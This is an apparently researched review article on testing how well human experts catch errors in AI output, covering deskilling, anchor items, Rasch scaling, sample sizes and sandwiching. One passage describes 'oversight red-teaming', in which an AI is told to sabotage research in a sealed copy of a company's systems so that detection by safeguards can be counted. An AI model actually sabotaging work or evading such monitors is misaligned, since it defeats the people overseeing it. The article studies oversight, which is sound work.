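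People and AIs still make different mistakes, so combining their answers could help. If someone could always tell whether to trust Sonnet or the unaided raters, they would be right on 78.0% of the questions. When raters see Sonnet's suggestions, that maximum falls to about 72%, because they repeat more of its mistakes. Shi and colleagues also tried 260 ways of choosing between the human and AI answers. Even with the best rule for each, the results averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two alone.

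#### How far to trust the result

The raters were not experts in the subjects they judged, so the size of the loss may differ for experts. Experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice better than beginners did, which suggests the loss would be smaller for experts, at least on familiar work. A group verdict from three people also differs from the verdict of one doctor or engineer working alone.

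The comparison doesn't prove that the help caused the change. Shi and colleagues ran each condition as a separate study and can't establish that they assigned raters at random, so different kinds of people may have signed up for each. They tested each kind of help with only one model, so a difference between the two kinds could come from the help or from the model. They also defined "AI wrong" by the answer the model gave alone, which was not always the advice that raters saw. On the factual and cultural questions, for instance, the model could search the web when it worked alone but not when it assisted raters.

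Shi and colleagues found and fixed two data-handling mistakes that would have distorted their results. On one dataset, leftover answers from an earlier collection gave the unaided condition about seven people per question instead of three. Larger groups tend to vote more accurately, so this made unaided judgement look better than it was. On another dataset, the software discarded 25.8% of the unaided answers because people had typed them in an unexpected format, but it discarded almost none of the answers given with split tasks. That error alone accounted for most of the apparent benefit of split tasks on that dataset. Comparisons of aided and unaided judgement need the same group size and answer format in both conditions.

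### What happens when the help is removed

Regular use of AI might also weaken people's unaided judgement. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

Sánchez describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI software. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients in the second period.

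The drop is unlikely to be chance, since its plausible range is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But the researchers did not assign doctors or periods at random, so something else may have changed over those six months. For example, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the season may have mattered. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for several factors, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded. The study also covered just one AI system and only highly experienced doctors, according to The Decoder.

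The share of patients in whom a doctor finds an adenoma is a weak measure for tracking skill. It depends partly on how many patients have one, which nobody knew, so it does not show what share of adenomas the doctor catches. Items of known quality, such as recorded examinations in which specialists had already found every adenoma, would avoid this problem. Researchers could test doctors on such recordings without AI, randomly assign some of them to use AI at work, and test everyone again some months later.

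Sánchez's review found no other direct evidence of this kind of loss among clinicians. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a study by Okumura and colleagues a reassuring sign that doctors can learn from the software over time.

Research outside medicine gives the worry some support. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) cites a randomised experiment in which students who practised maths with an unrestricted chatbot later did worse on an unaided exam than students who had practised without a chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. The paper also cites a month-long study in which people judged whether claims were true. Talking to an AI improved their judgements at the time, but their unaided accuracy on new claims fell over the month. The study had no comparison group, so accuracy may have fallen just because the later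 claims were harder.

Trattner proposes that people maintain their judgment mainly by checking evidence themselves, and that an assistant that is nearly always right gives them little reason to check. If so, better assistants could erode people's unaided skill faster. So far Trattner has tested the idea only in simulations, whose results depend on their assumptions.

Asking people for their own verdict before they see the AI's answer reduced overreliance in research that Trattner cites, and Dong and colleagues used this order with the teaching videos. It doesn't fully protect people, though. The freelancers in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues gave an estimate first and still grew more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. This order would also give a tester an unaided and then an aided verdict from the same person on the same item. However, the aided verdicts might look better than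 they would at work, because people who have already committed to an answer may resist bad advice more than people who see the AI's answer from the start.

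## How can accuracy be compared across model generations?

Testers can compare experts' accuracy across model generations by reusing some items in every round of testing and by having today's experts judge older models' outputs alongside new ones. If experts judge each generation's outputs only once, when the model comes out, a fall in the share of errors they catch could have several causes. The errors may have become harder to catch, the tasks may have become harder, or the experts may have changed or had less time.

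### When the errors change

Suppose reviewers catch 80% of easy errors, such as a total that doesn't add up, and 30% of hard ones, such as a wrong assumption behind a calculation. If half of a model's errors are easy, the reviewers catch 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55% of them. If only a tenth of a better model's errors are easy, they catch 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 30% = 35%. The catch rate falls by 20 points even though the reviewers are just as good at catching each kind of error.

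This can happen simply because developers remove the easy errors first. A model that made 50 easy and 50 hard errors in every 1,000 outputs might be followed by one that makes 5 easy and 45 hard ones. Reviewers would still miss fewer errors in all, about 32 instead of 45.

Some evidence suggests that the mix does change in this way, though it comes from AI judges. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), 15 AI models checked solutions written by 15 others, and nearly all had more trouble catching stronger models' errors. When a strong model overlooks a case early on, it tends to carry the mistake consistently through the rest of its solution, so no later step contradicts it.

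The remedy for a fall in accuracy depends on its cause. Experts who have lost skill need practice, and experts in a hurry need more time. Neither may help much if the errors are of a kind the experts could never catch.

### Running one round

Suppose a hospital wants to know how well its doctors check AI-written discharge summaries, which tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital. One round of testing could go like this:

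1. The hospital picks 300 past cases that are typical of its patients, and saves the records and the exact instructions for the AI. Every model generation gets the same cases, so the tasks can't become harder unnoticed.
2. Each new model writes a summary of every case. Staff keep its first attempt, along with the model's version and the date. They have to do this while the model is still available, because companies retire old models.
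3. Specialists with the full record and plenty of time work out which summaries are flawed. They note what each error is, where it is and how much harm it could do.
4. Staff mix in sound summaries as known-good controls. These should come from the same models as the flawed ones, unlike METR's human-written controls.
5. Staff remove model names and dates, and shuffle the generations together within each session. A doctor who knows that a summary came from the newest model may check it less carefully.
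6. Every doctor gets the same number of minutes for each summary, and staff record how many they used.
7. For each summary, the doctor records a verdict, a reason and a level of confidence. A doctor who rejects a summary for being too long hasn't caught the wrong dose in it, and only the reason shows this. The confidence ratings show whether flawed summaries worry doctors more than sound ones, wherever each doctor draws the line.
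8. For each generation, the hospital reports the catch rate, the false-alarm rate and d′, with an interval around each. It also reports the catch rate for each kind of error, because an average can hide a changing mix.

Specialists also have to build the answer key the same way in each round, because the method can change the results a lot. University of Washington's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* describes experts who were unreliable when they labelled claims from scratch. They did far better when they compared new evidence from an AI with the benchmark's original reasoning, and accuracy on a hidden test set rose from 60.8% to 90.9% over four rounds. If the hospital adopts a better method like this one, it should also use it to redo the answer keys for earlier rounds. Otherwise the doctors' scores could jump even if their judgment hasn't improved.

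Sessions should probably be short. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), people judged whether news texts came from a person or an AI, and after about 30 items they became less accurate and more inclined to answer "fake". But the 1,054 participants made only 2,318 judgements, about two each, so few can have reached 30. Whatever the session length, shuffling the order of items protects the comparison, because tiredness then affects all model generations equally.

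The hospital would need separate rounds, or separate groups of doctors, to measure unaided and aided accuracy. It should also split the aided results by whether the AI assistant was right, as Shi and colleagues did with q0 and q1.

### Judging old outputs again

In this design, the tasks and the time limit stay fixed. The current experts also have to judge the older model's outputs, to show whether accuracy changed because the errors changed or because the experts did. Suppose the reviewers in the earlier example have lost some skill and now catch 70% of easy errors and 20% of hard ones.

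| | Older model's errors (half easy) | Newer model's errors (a tenth easy) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in the first round | 55% | The model didn't exist yet |
| Experts now | 45% | 25% |

A tester who measured each model only at its release would see the share of errors that experts catch fall from 55% to 25%. Ten points of that fall come from the experts, who now catch 45% of the older model's errors, down from 55%. The other 20 points arise because the newer model's errors are harder to catch, since the same experts caught only 25% of them in the same sessions.

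When the judges are AI models, testers can pair every generation of judge with every generation of material, because an old model can judge new material. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) did this with three generations of AI detectors and texts from several generations of models. The oldest detectors labeled most texts human, regardless of who wrote them. The newest did much better, but still missed 13.4% of the texts from their own generation, which were the hardest to detect. So the detector's generation mostly affected the kinds of mistakes it made, while the text's generation mostly affected how often it passed as human. The study tested whether detectors could identify authorship, but the same design works for testing whether judges can find errors.

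Testers can use the same subset of old outputs, both flawed and sound, as anchor items in every round, because judging all the old outputs again each time would soon use up the budget. Returning experts may remember an anchor, so the subset has to be large enough to give them anchors they haven't judged before.

Reusing the same questions isn't always enough to make scores comparable, as happened in the 1980s with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests American schoolchildren. Its 1986 results seemed to show that in two years reading had become substantially worse among 9- and 17-year-olds but slightly better among 13-year-olds, according to *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988). The testing company held the results back for more than five months, according to *NAEP’s ‘Anomaly’ Blamed on Changes In Test’s Design* (Rothman, 1988).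 A government panel then concluded that the drop came mostly from changes to the test, such as giving it 22 days earlier in the year than in 1984 and asking more background questions.

Zwick (1992) attributes some of the apparent drop to changes in the order and context of the reused questions. One panel member, the reading researcher Jeanne Chall, disagreed and thought that children really were reading worse, partly because schools had moved away from phonics. Education Week (1990) reports that a later analysis found only a slight decline in 1986 and a return to the 1984 level in 1988, which fits the panel's explanation better than Chall's. The panel advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure". For a test of experts, this means keeping the instructions, the time of year, the session length and the items around each anchor the same.

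### Putting every round on one scale

Anchors also make it possible to compare rounds in which most of the items are new. The usual tool for this is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch and common in school testing. In the model, as *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) sets out, the chance of a correct response depends on the difference between a person's ability and an item's difficulty. For experts judging AI work, this becomes

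logit P(correct verdict) = expert skill − item difficulty

The logit of a probability P is ln(P / (1 − P)). It is 0 at 50%, about 1.39 at 80% and about −0.85 at 30%. An expert whose skill equals an item's difficulty judges the item correctly half the time.

Suppose first-round reviewers catch 80% of easy errors and 30% of hard ones. If their skill is set to 0, the difficulty of an easy error is −1.39 and that of a hard one is 0.85. In the next round, the reviewers catch only 70% of the easy anchors, which is a logit of 0.85. Because the anchors are the same, the reviewers' skill has fallen to 0.85 − 1.39 = −0.54. The model then predicts a logit of −0.54 − 0.85 = −1.39 for hard anchors, or a catch rate of 20%.

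Testers can now place new items on the old scale. If the second-round reviewers catch a new error 40% of the time (a logit of −0.41), its difficulty is −0.54 + 0.41 = −0.13. The first-round reviewers never saw this error, but they would have caught it about 53% of the time. Repeating this calculation for all of the newer model's errors gives an estimate for the empty cell in the table.

This calculation is impossible without anchors, because the model uses only the difference between skill and difficulty. Adding 1 to every skill and every difficulty leaves all of its predictions unchanged, so a round with better experts and harder errors can look exactly like a round with worse experts and easier errors.

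An example from *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) suggests that one anchor is too few. Sachdeva and Boudol compared how people and nine AI models rated hateful comments, and lined up the two scales using a single question about each comment's sentiment. The milder questions, such as those on respect and insult, were spaced similarly on both scales, but the questions on dehumanization, violence and genocide were much further apart for the AI models. Lining up the scales on the genocide question instead would have shifted the whole comparison.

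Testers can check their anchors in the same way. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) fixed the difficulty of 14 questions about computers and mobile devices using people's answers, then scored AI-generated answers on that scale. As a check, it also re-estimated the difficulties from the AI answers. A tester could re-estimate the anchors' difficulties with each new round of experts. If the Rasch model holds, all the anchors should become easier or harder by about the same number of logits. An anchor that becomes much easier while the others become harder has probably leaked.

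The simple model has a serious flaw for this purpose, which is that it can confuse skill with strictness. A reviewer who rejects everything gets every flawed item right, so a model fitted to flawed items alone would rate them as brilliant. Many-facet Rasch models, which Sachdeva and Boudol use, include a separate term for each rater's severity. Here the term would count in a reviewer's favour on flawed items and against them on sound ones:

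logit P(rejects a flawed item) = skill + severity − difficulty

logit P(approves a sound item) = skill − severity − difficulty

On items of difficulty 0, a reviewer who rejects 80% of the flawed items and 50% of the sound ones has a skill of 0.69 and a severity of 0.69. A reviewer who rejects two thirds of the flawed items and one third of the sound ones has the same skill but a severity of 0. The two reviewers judge equally well but use different thresholds, much as two people can have the same d′ but different values of c.

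Severity could also drift in aided rounds when the hospital replaces its AI assistant with a newer one. Sachdeva and Boudol found that among 33 AI models that rated the same 70 comments, more capable models tended to set a higher bar for calling a comment hateful. The correlation was 0.52, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one.

### How many judgements a round needs

A test should be large enough to notice a fall that people would care about. The standard formula for comparing two rates gives the number of judgements of flawed items for each generation:

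n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates. The 1.96 gives the test at most a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none. The 0.84 gives it an 80% chance (its power) of detecting a real fall from p₁ to p₂. For a fall from 60% to 50%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385.

| Fall in the catch rate | Independent judgements of flawed items per generation |
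|---|---|
| 60% to 40% | 95 |
| 60% to 50% | 385 |
| 60% to 55% | 1,531 |

The judgements are rarely independent, because testers ask each expert to judge many items and show each item to several experts. If one doctor is unusually careless, then 20 verdicts from that doctor tell us less than 20 verdicts from 20 doctors. To allow for this, testers can multiply n by

1 + (a − 1) × r + (b − 1) × s

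where a is the number of flawed items each expert judges, b is the number of experts who judge each item, r is the share of the variation in verdicts that comes from differences between experts, and s is the share that comes from differences between items. Suppose a is 20, b is 4, r is 5% and s is 20%. The multiplier is then 2.55, and the 385 judgements become about 980.

Where possible, the same experts should judge both generations, so that differences between experts largely cancel out. About 600 judgements are then enough, with 4 experts judging each of 150 flawed items. Even 150 flawed items could be hard to find. If a model gets 5% of its summaries wrong, specialists would have to check about 3,000 summaries to find that many, and many more for a better model. Having 10 experts judge each flawed item would reduce the number of flawed items needed only to about 106, and would raise the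 number of judgements to about 1,060.

Confidence intervals need the same allowance. The 44% catch rate that Dong and colleagues found comes from 312 judgements, with 12 raters each checking the same 26 planted errors. If those judgements were independent, the true rate would plausibly lie between 38% and 50%. Under the shares of variation assumed above, the range widens to about 32% to 56%. So a catch rate of 35% in a second round with new errors would not show that the raters had become worse.

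### What can spoil the comparison

An answer key can leak if doctors talk to each other about a test case, such as the summary with the wrong insulin dose. The cases can also get into training data, and an AI assistant may then recall the right verdicts. To limit leaks, testers can keep the items private and replace a few anchors in each round, as long as enough of the old ones remain. NAEP's analysts recommended using new items for long-term trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive tests. By then, testers know how difficult the new items are relative to the old ones.

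Experts who know they are being tested may also be more careful than usual. Threat image projection and blind proficiency testing avoid this by hiding test items in ordinary work, but a hospital doing the same would have to make sure that no test summary reached a real patient's doctor.

Most tests also contain far more errors than real work does, which probably makes experts more alert. But tests with realistic error rates are expensive. The table below assumes 600 judgements of flawed items per generation, 10 minutes per judgement and $100 an hour per expert.

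| Share of items flawed | Judgements per generation | Expert hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,200 | 200 | $20,000 |
| 20% | 3,000 | 500 | $50,000 |
| 2% | 30,000 | 5,000 | $500,000 |

These costs don't include the specialists who build the answer key. A sensible compromise is to use the same share of flawed items in every round, perhaps 20%, and occasionally run a much smaller hidden test with a realistic share of flawed items. The main series would show whether experts are getting better or worse at telling flawed work from sound work, but only the hidden test could show whether they have stopped checking carefully because errors have become rare.

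Volunteers may not be typical reviewers, and the kind of person who volunteers can change from round to round. METR (2026) had this problem when it repeated a study of how AI affects programmers' speed. In early 2025, it found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. For the repeat, which began that August, it recruited 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they held back some tasks for the same reason.

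The returning developers were 18% faster with AI and the new ones 4% faster, though both estimates had wide intervals that included no effect. METR concluded that its data did not reliably show the size of the change and probably understated how much AI was helping. A test of unaided judgement could go wrong in the same way. As experts come to rely on AI, those who rely on it most may refuse to judge work without it. A test based on the remaining volunteers would then underestimate how much unaided skill had declined.

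Paying well and keeping the unaided sessions short should help. Testers should also report results for returning and new experts separately. The returning experts' results show whether the same people have changed. New experts haven't had practice from earlier rounds, and if testers choose them at random from the profession, their results show whether its typical member has changed.

### Series that exist and series that people have proposed

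Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) come closest to a series of tests with a human baseline in *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, but they repeated the test only with AI models. For the baseline, 1,667 adults had judged whether portraits were real photographs or AI images, and were right 85% of the time. The researchers gave 198 of the same portraits to 14 AI models in June 2026 and to five newer ones about four weeks later.

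| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Adults in their 20s | 88.5% |
| Best model in June 2026 | 87.1% |
| Best model in July 2026 | 92.8% |

The study has much of what a good series needs, including fixed items, identical instructions, d′ and c for every judge, and intervals that allow for several portraits showing the same person. But the fake portraits date from July 2025, and people may have become better at spotting AI images since then. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't test this. The judges were also asked to spot AI images rather than mistakes.

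Their results are also evidence against using a fixed AI judge as a cheap way to measure how hard each generation's errors are. When the researchers changed the four labelled examples that each model saw first, the models changed their answer at least once on about a quarter of the portraits, and one model's accuracy ranged from 64.0% to 82.2%.

In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over about six months, during which daily use of AI rose from 52.4% to 95.7%. The rounds had 21, 36 and 23 participants, with people joining and leaving between them, and the study had no comparison group or significance tests. Accuracy ranged from 95.2% on the simplest problems to 47.8% on the most complex, but these figures don't show whether accuracy changed over time. Participants were also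 solving problems, often with AI, rather than judging AI work of known quality.

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call the capacity for oversight a "perishable skill" and want institutions to test it periodically without AI help. They suggest giving programmers code with planted bugs and clinicians medical charts with planted errors. If people fail, they argue, the institution should change how its staff work with AI or admit that their oversight is a formality. The proposal assumes that oversight collapses suddenly once understanding drops below a threshold, but Lin and colleagues give no pass mark and no data showing where the threshold lies. A series with anchor items could show whether the decline is sudden or gradual.

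*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures for companies that use AI to develop AI, two of which are similar to a catch rate. In "oversight red-teaming", a company tells an AI to sabotage the company's research in a sealed-off copy of its systems, and counts how often its safeguards detect the sabotage. The result reflects the whole oversight system, including automated monitors, so it wouldn't show whether the human reviewers had become worse.

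The other measure, "oversight effectiveness retrospectives", looks back at real AI outputs and records which ones had defects, what kind of review they had gone through and when someone found each defect. Dividing the defects that reviewers found by all the defects ever found gives a rough catch rate. If reviewers found 80 defects and another 20 turned up later, the catch rate is 80%. If a further 100 were never found, the true rate is 40%.

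The rough rate is especially misleading for comparing generations. People have had less time to discover defects in a newer model's work, so the newest generation's reviewers would nearly always look best. Companies could avoid this by counting only the defects found within, say, six months of each output. Chan and colleagues say that this measure takes the most effort of those they recommend for tracking oversight. They also warn that human trials are hard to compare over time because participants differ in skill, which is the problem that anchors address.

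In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose testing whether people understand their own AI-assisted research. Independent auditors would pick a piece of a company's AI research, and the people responsible would have to explain it without AI help. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could. According to Bodkin and colleagues, no published scheme for overseeing leading AI companies yet makes further development depend on this kind of evidence.

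Like a thesis defence, such an audit tests whether researchers can explain their work more than whether they can detect errors in it. People can explain an experiment's design well and still miss the bug that ruined it. The auditors would also grade different projects each time, so a change in the pass rate could come from the projects or from the auditors. Auditors could add a small detection test by showing the researchers their own code with one planted error.

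## What can be tested when experts cannot agree on the right answer?

Without an independent way to check the answer, a test can show that experts contradict each other or themselves, but not that they are wrong as a group. A biopsy or a Lean proof can provide that check because it doesn't depend on the judgement being tested. For a research plan or a business strategy, the only answer key available is usually the opinion of other experts, so the key will include any mistakes the experts share.

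For example, Bowkis and colleagues recall that most nineteenth-century physicists believed in the luminiferous aether, a substance that light waves supposedly travelled through. If someone had tested physicists in 1880 on statements about light, using an answer key written by the leading physicists of the day, believers in the aether would have scored well and the rare doubter would have been marked wrong. Physicists changed their minds only after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905.

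### What disagreement can show

If two experts give different answers to a question that has one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. So if pairs of experts disagree on a share D of the questions, then

average error rate ≥ D / 2

Experts who disagree 30% of the time must be wrong at least 15% of the time on average. But experts can also agree on a wrong answer, as the 12 raters did when they all accepted the wrong account of meiosis.

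Estimating experts' accuracy from how often they agree requires assuming that their mistakes are unrelated. Under that assumption, two experts who are each right with probability p on two-option questions agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so experts who are right 80% of the time agree 68% of the time. Experts with similar training probably share some mistakes, which would make them agree more often than this and look more accurate than they are.

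Testers can also show an expert the same pair of options twice, reversing the order the second time. An expert who picks whichever option comes first has contradicted themselves, and testers can see this without an answer key. This exposes careless judges, but a judge who wrongly prefers the same option both times will pass.

### Work that is hard to supervise

Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answers. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, though some are still easy to judge. Few people could define exactly what a bus looks like, but nearly everyone can tell whether a photograph contains one. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise if human judgement of it is systematically flawed, meaning that people tend to err in the same direction.

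More judges help only if their mistakes are unrelated. In that case, a majority vote of three experts who are each right 80% of the time is right about 90% of the time. If all three hold the same false belief, the vote will be wrong too.

Bowkis and colleagues' examples include judging whether an AI that behaves well in a safety test would also behave well where it could do serious harm, and deciding which lines of research to fund. A company choosing which product to develop has much the same problem, since nobody sees how the rejected product would have sold.

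Experiments have corrected many of physicists' wrong judgements. Bowkis and colleagues think experiments do this less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. They think experiments could fail altogether to correct judgements about the safety of very advanced AI, because people might discover a mistaken assessment only after releasing a dangerous system.

Under their definition, these tasks have no outside check, so nobody can demonstrate that judgement of them is systematically flawed. The argument that it is flawed rests on analogy with episodes like the aether, where a check eventually became available. The analogy seems a good reason for caution, but it doesn't measure how well experts judge these tasks.

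### How far researchers agree about research plans

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well AI models predict which AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. They first had to find out how much the researchers agreed with each other. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (the level of a full-time safety researcher).

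Four researchers judged the proposals for each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The pairs didn't talk to each other, so Baig and colleagues could check one pair's preferences against the other's. The table shows how often the pairs agreed, where chance is 50%.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
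|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Researchers working alone agreed barely more often than chance. Discussion didn't increase agreement overall. Agreement was higher only when the researcher felt strongly confident, and those cases made up less than a fifth of the comparisons after discussion.

For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had judged with strong confidence after discussion and scored at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, and the answer key for each is the preference of the researcher who judged it. One researcher supplied about 40% of the answers.

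The human score of 77% is an estimate, because the proposals answered different questions in 74 of the 92 pairs, and often no other researcher had scored both. For these pairs, Baig and colleagues randomly picked one score for each proposal from researchers who hadn't discussed it with the person who set the key, and counted the higher-scoring proposal as the preferred one. Leaving out seven ties, this preference matched the key 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, the match rate was 83%.

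Some people score more generously than others, so mixing two people's scores adds noise, and the 77% may be slightly low for these pairs. But Baig and colleagues chose clear-cut pairs, and they tested their filters on the same judgements that produced the estimate. On a typical pair of proposals, the researchers agreed about half the time.

#### What the models' scores mean

The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched the key on 60% of the pairs, and the weakest on about 41%. With only 92 pairs, a model has to score about ten points away from 50% before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. Fable 5 only just reached that threshold, and no other model did, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

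These scores could mean that the models judge research badly, but some of the gap seems to exist because they judge it differently from the researchers. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score was 60%, so it must have been right on only about 4 of the other 18 pairs. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to dwell on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models still gave this a lot of weight. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models scored 17 points higher on those 18 pairs.

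Even a model with perfect judgement would score below 100%. If the researchers who set the answer key and those who checked it were equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes, 77% agreement would mean that each was right about 87% of the time, so a perfect model would also score about 87%. If all ten researchers were wrong about something, such as which safety techniques will work on future systems, the perfect model would score lower still, because the key would mark its correct answers wrong.

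On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *TASTE* objected that the researchers had discussed their judgements and the models had not. One of the benchmark's creators agreed that it would be fairer to say models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another commenter calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, which fits the schedule of two and a half hours for 15 proposals. People who read that quickly may disagree because they are rushed rather than because the question is hard.

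Recordings of the discussions partly support this. Baig and colleagues had an AI sort the causes of disagreement. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Testers could measure how often researchers make such mistakes, for example by including a proposal that repeats a published study and counting how many researchers notice. In 23% of cases, the researchers expected different experimental results, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. More reading time probably would not have settled these disagreements.

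#### An hour for each comparison

The professional graders in OpenAI's GDPval took over an hour for each comparison and agreed with each other 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues asked them which piece of work was better, taking style and format into account, so two graders could disagree without either being mistaken. If every comparison did have one right answer, the graders would have been wrong at least 14.5% of the time on average.

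Some of the 71% agreement may also come from shared prejudice. The work was unlabelled, but Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that graders may have recognized its source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. Graders who all dislike AI-looking work will agree more often without judging it any better. An automated grader trained to imitate the experts agreed with them 66% of the time, and may have done so partly by learning the same prejudice.

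### Non-experts as stand-ins for experts

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way round this problem that researchers call sandwiching. Non-experts, often with some kind of help, judge work that only experts can judge reliably. As Zhou, Xi and colleagues explain in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), the model sits between the two groups. It can do a task that the non-experts can't check alone, but the experts can still tell whether it did the task properly. The experts' judgments serve as the answer key, and the non-experts stand in for future experts judging AI that is more capable than they are. In an early sandwiching study, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who could chat with an AI did better than either the AI or people working alone.

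Sandwiching needs questions with a large gap between experts and everyone else. GPQA, which Rein and colleagues published in 2023, has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were studying for a doctorate in the subject answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they later recognized. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, compared with 25% for guessing, despite spending more than half an hour per question on average with full use of the web. Leading models have since scored higher than both groups, but the questions still separate people who know the subject from people who don't.

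The inference from sandwiching assumes that the gap between outsiders and experts is like the gap between experts and a stronger AI. It may be too optimistic, because outsiders lack knowledge that other people have already written down, so a helpful AI can point them to a textbook where they can check its claims. Experts judging an idea that is new to everyone have no textbook. But experts also know what good evidence looks like in their field and can demand an experiment, so they may cope better than outsiders do. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

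Sandwiching also excludes work that is hard to supervise, because the experts have to be able to write a reliable key.

Researchers sometimes save money by replacing the people in sandwiching experiments, including the judges, with AI models. Zhou and colleagues tested a system that helps non-experts specify a website by answering simple questions. With GPT-5 writing the specification, the system captured 67% of the intended requirements, compared with 50% when users just chatted with the model. In these tests, one language model played the user and another marked most of the results, although the researchers also ran smaller trials with people. The system may well be useful, but the main experiment is weak evidence of how well people judge.

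### Ruling out wrong answers

Specialists can sometimes reject an answer without knowing the right one. A cardiologist might be sure that a patient's illness isn't a heart disease but not know what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI's accuracy from judgements like this.

Their method applies to questions with K possible answers, each of which falls within one specialist's field. For each question, the tester picks a specialist at random and asks whether the answer in that specialist's field is the right one. A "yes" gives the tester the full answer, and a "no" rules out one option. An AI that chose wrongly will have picked the ruled-out option by chance 1 time in K − 1. If q is the share of the "no" questions on which the AI avoided the ruled-out option, its accuracy is therefore

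A = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

If there are four options and the AI avoids the ruled-out one 90% of the time, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%.

Each "no" carries less information than a full answer, so the tester needs 1 + (K − 2) / A times as many of them for the same precision, where K is the number of options and A is the AI's accuracy. If the AI is right 70% of the time, that is about 3.9 times as many with four options and about 12.4 times as many with ten.

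The ruled-out answers are more useful than the estimate for testing judges. If the AI chose an option that a specialist has ruled out, the tester can show that flawed answer to general doctors and measure how often they catch the error. Sound answers for the test can come only from questions where a specialist said "yes" and the AI gave the same answer, because an answer that only avoided the ruled-out option may still be wrong.

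These estimates assume that specialists are right when they rule out an answer. Suppose that, on questions with four options, specialists reject the right answer in their own field one time in five but never accept a wrong one. An AI that is right 90% of the time then appears to be right only about 74% of the time, because some of its correct answers count as ruled out. For an AI that is right half the time, the estimate falls only to about 44%. The same rate of specialist error therefore lowers the estimate more as models improve, which a tester could mistake for a slowdown in AI progress.

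The method is also still circular, though less so, because a misconception shared by all cardiologists would end up in the answer key. And it needs a fixed list of possible answers, which a research proposal or a corporate strategy doesn't have.

### Waiting for results

Some fuzzy judgements can be checked later against outcomes, as forecasts can. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) describes a benchmark of choices between two options. Reviewers who knew the outcomes agreed with the benchmark's answer in 170 of the 172 judgements in which they had a clear preference. Hindsight probably accounts for some of this agreement, because anyone who knows which option worked can think of reasons why it was better.

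Later events can be hard to interpret, though. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) compares research questions in astronomy with what later happened in the field. A non-expert and a professional annotation team labelled 90 items by reading abstracts. Their agreement was 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two leading AI models agreed with each other at 0.60, and every pair of models agreed more closely than any model did with either set of human labels. This doesn't make the models' labels right, because models trained on similar text may share misreadings. The paper recommends redesigning the labels and measuring human agreement before scoring any judge against them.

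A simpler outcome to measure is how often other researchers cite a paper. *TastyBench* ranks papers by citation velocity, the rate at which they gain citations:

V(t) = dC / dt

where C is the total number of citations so far. This requires no panel of experts, but a citation is itself an expert's judgement that a paper matters, so a whole field can still be wrong together. In 1880, a paper on the aether might have done very well.

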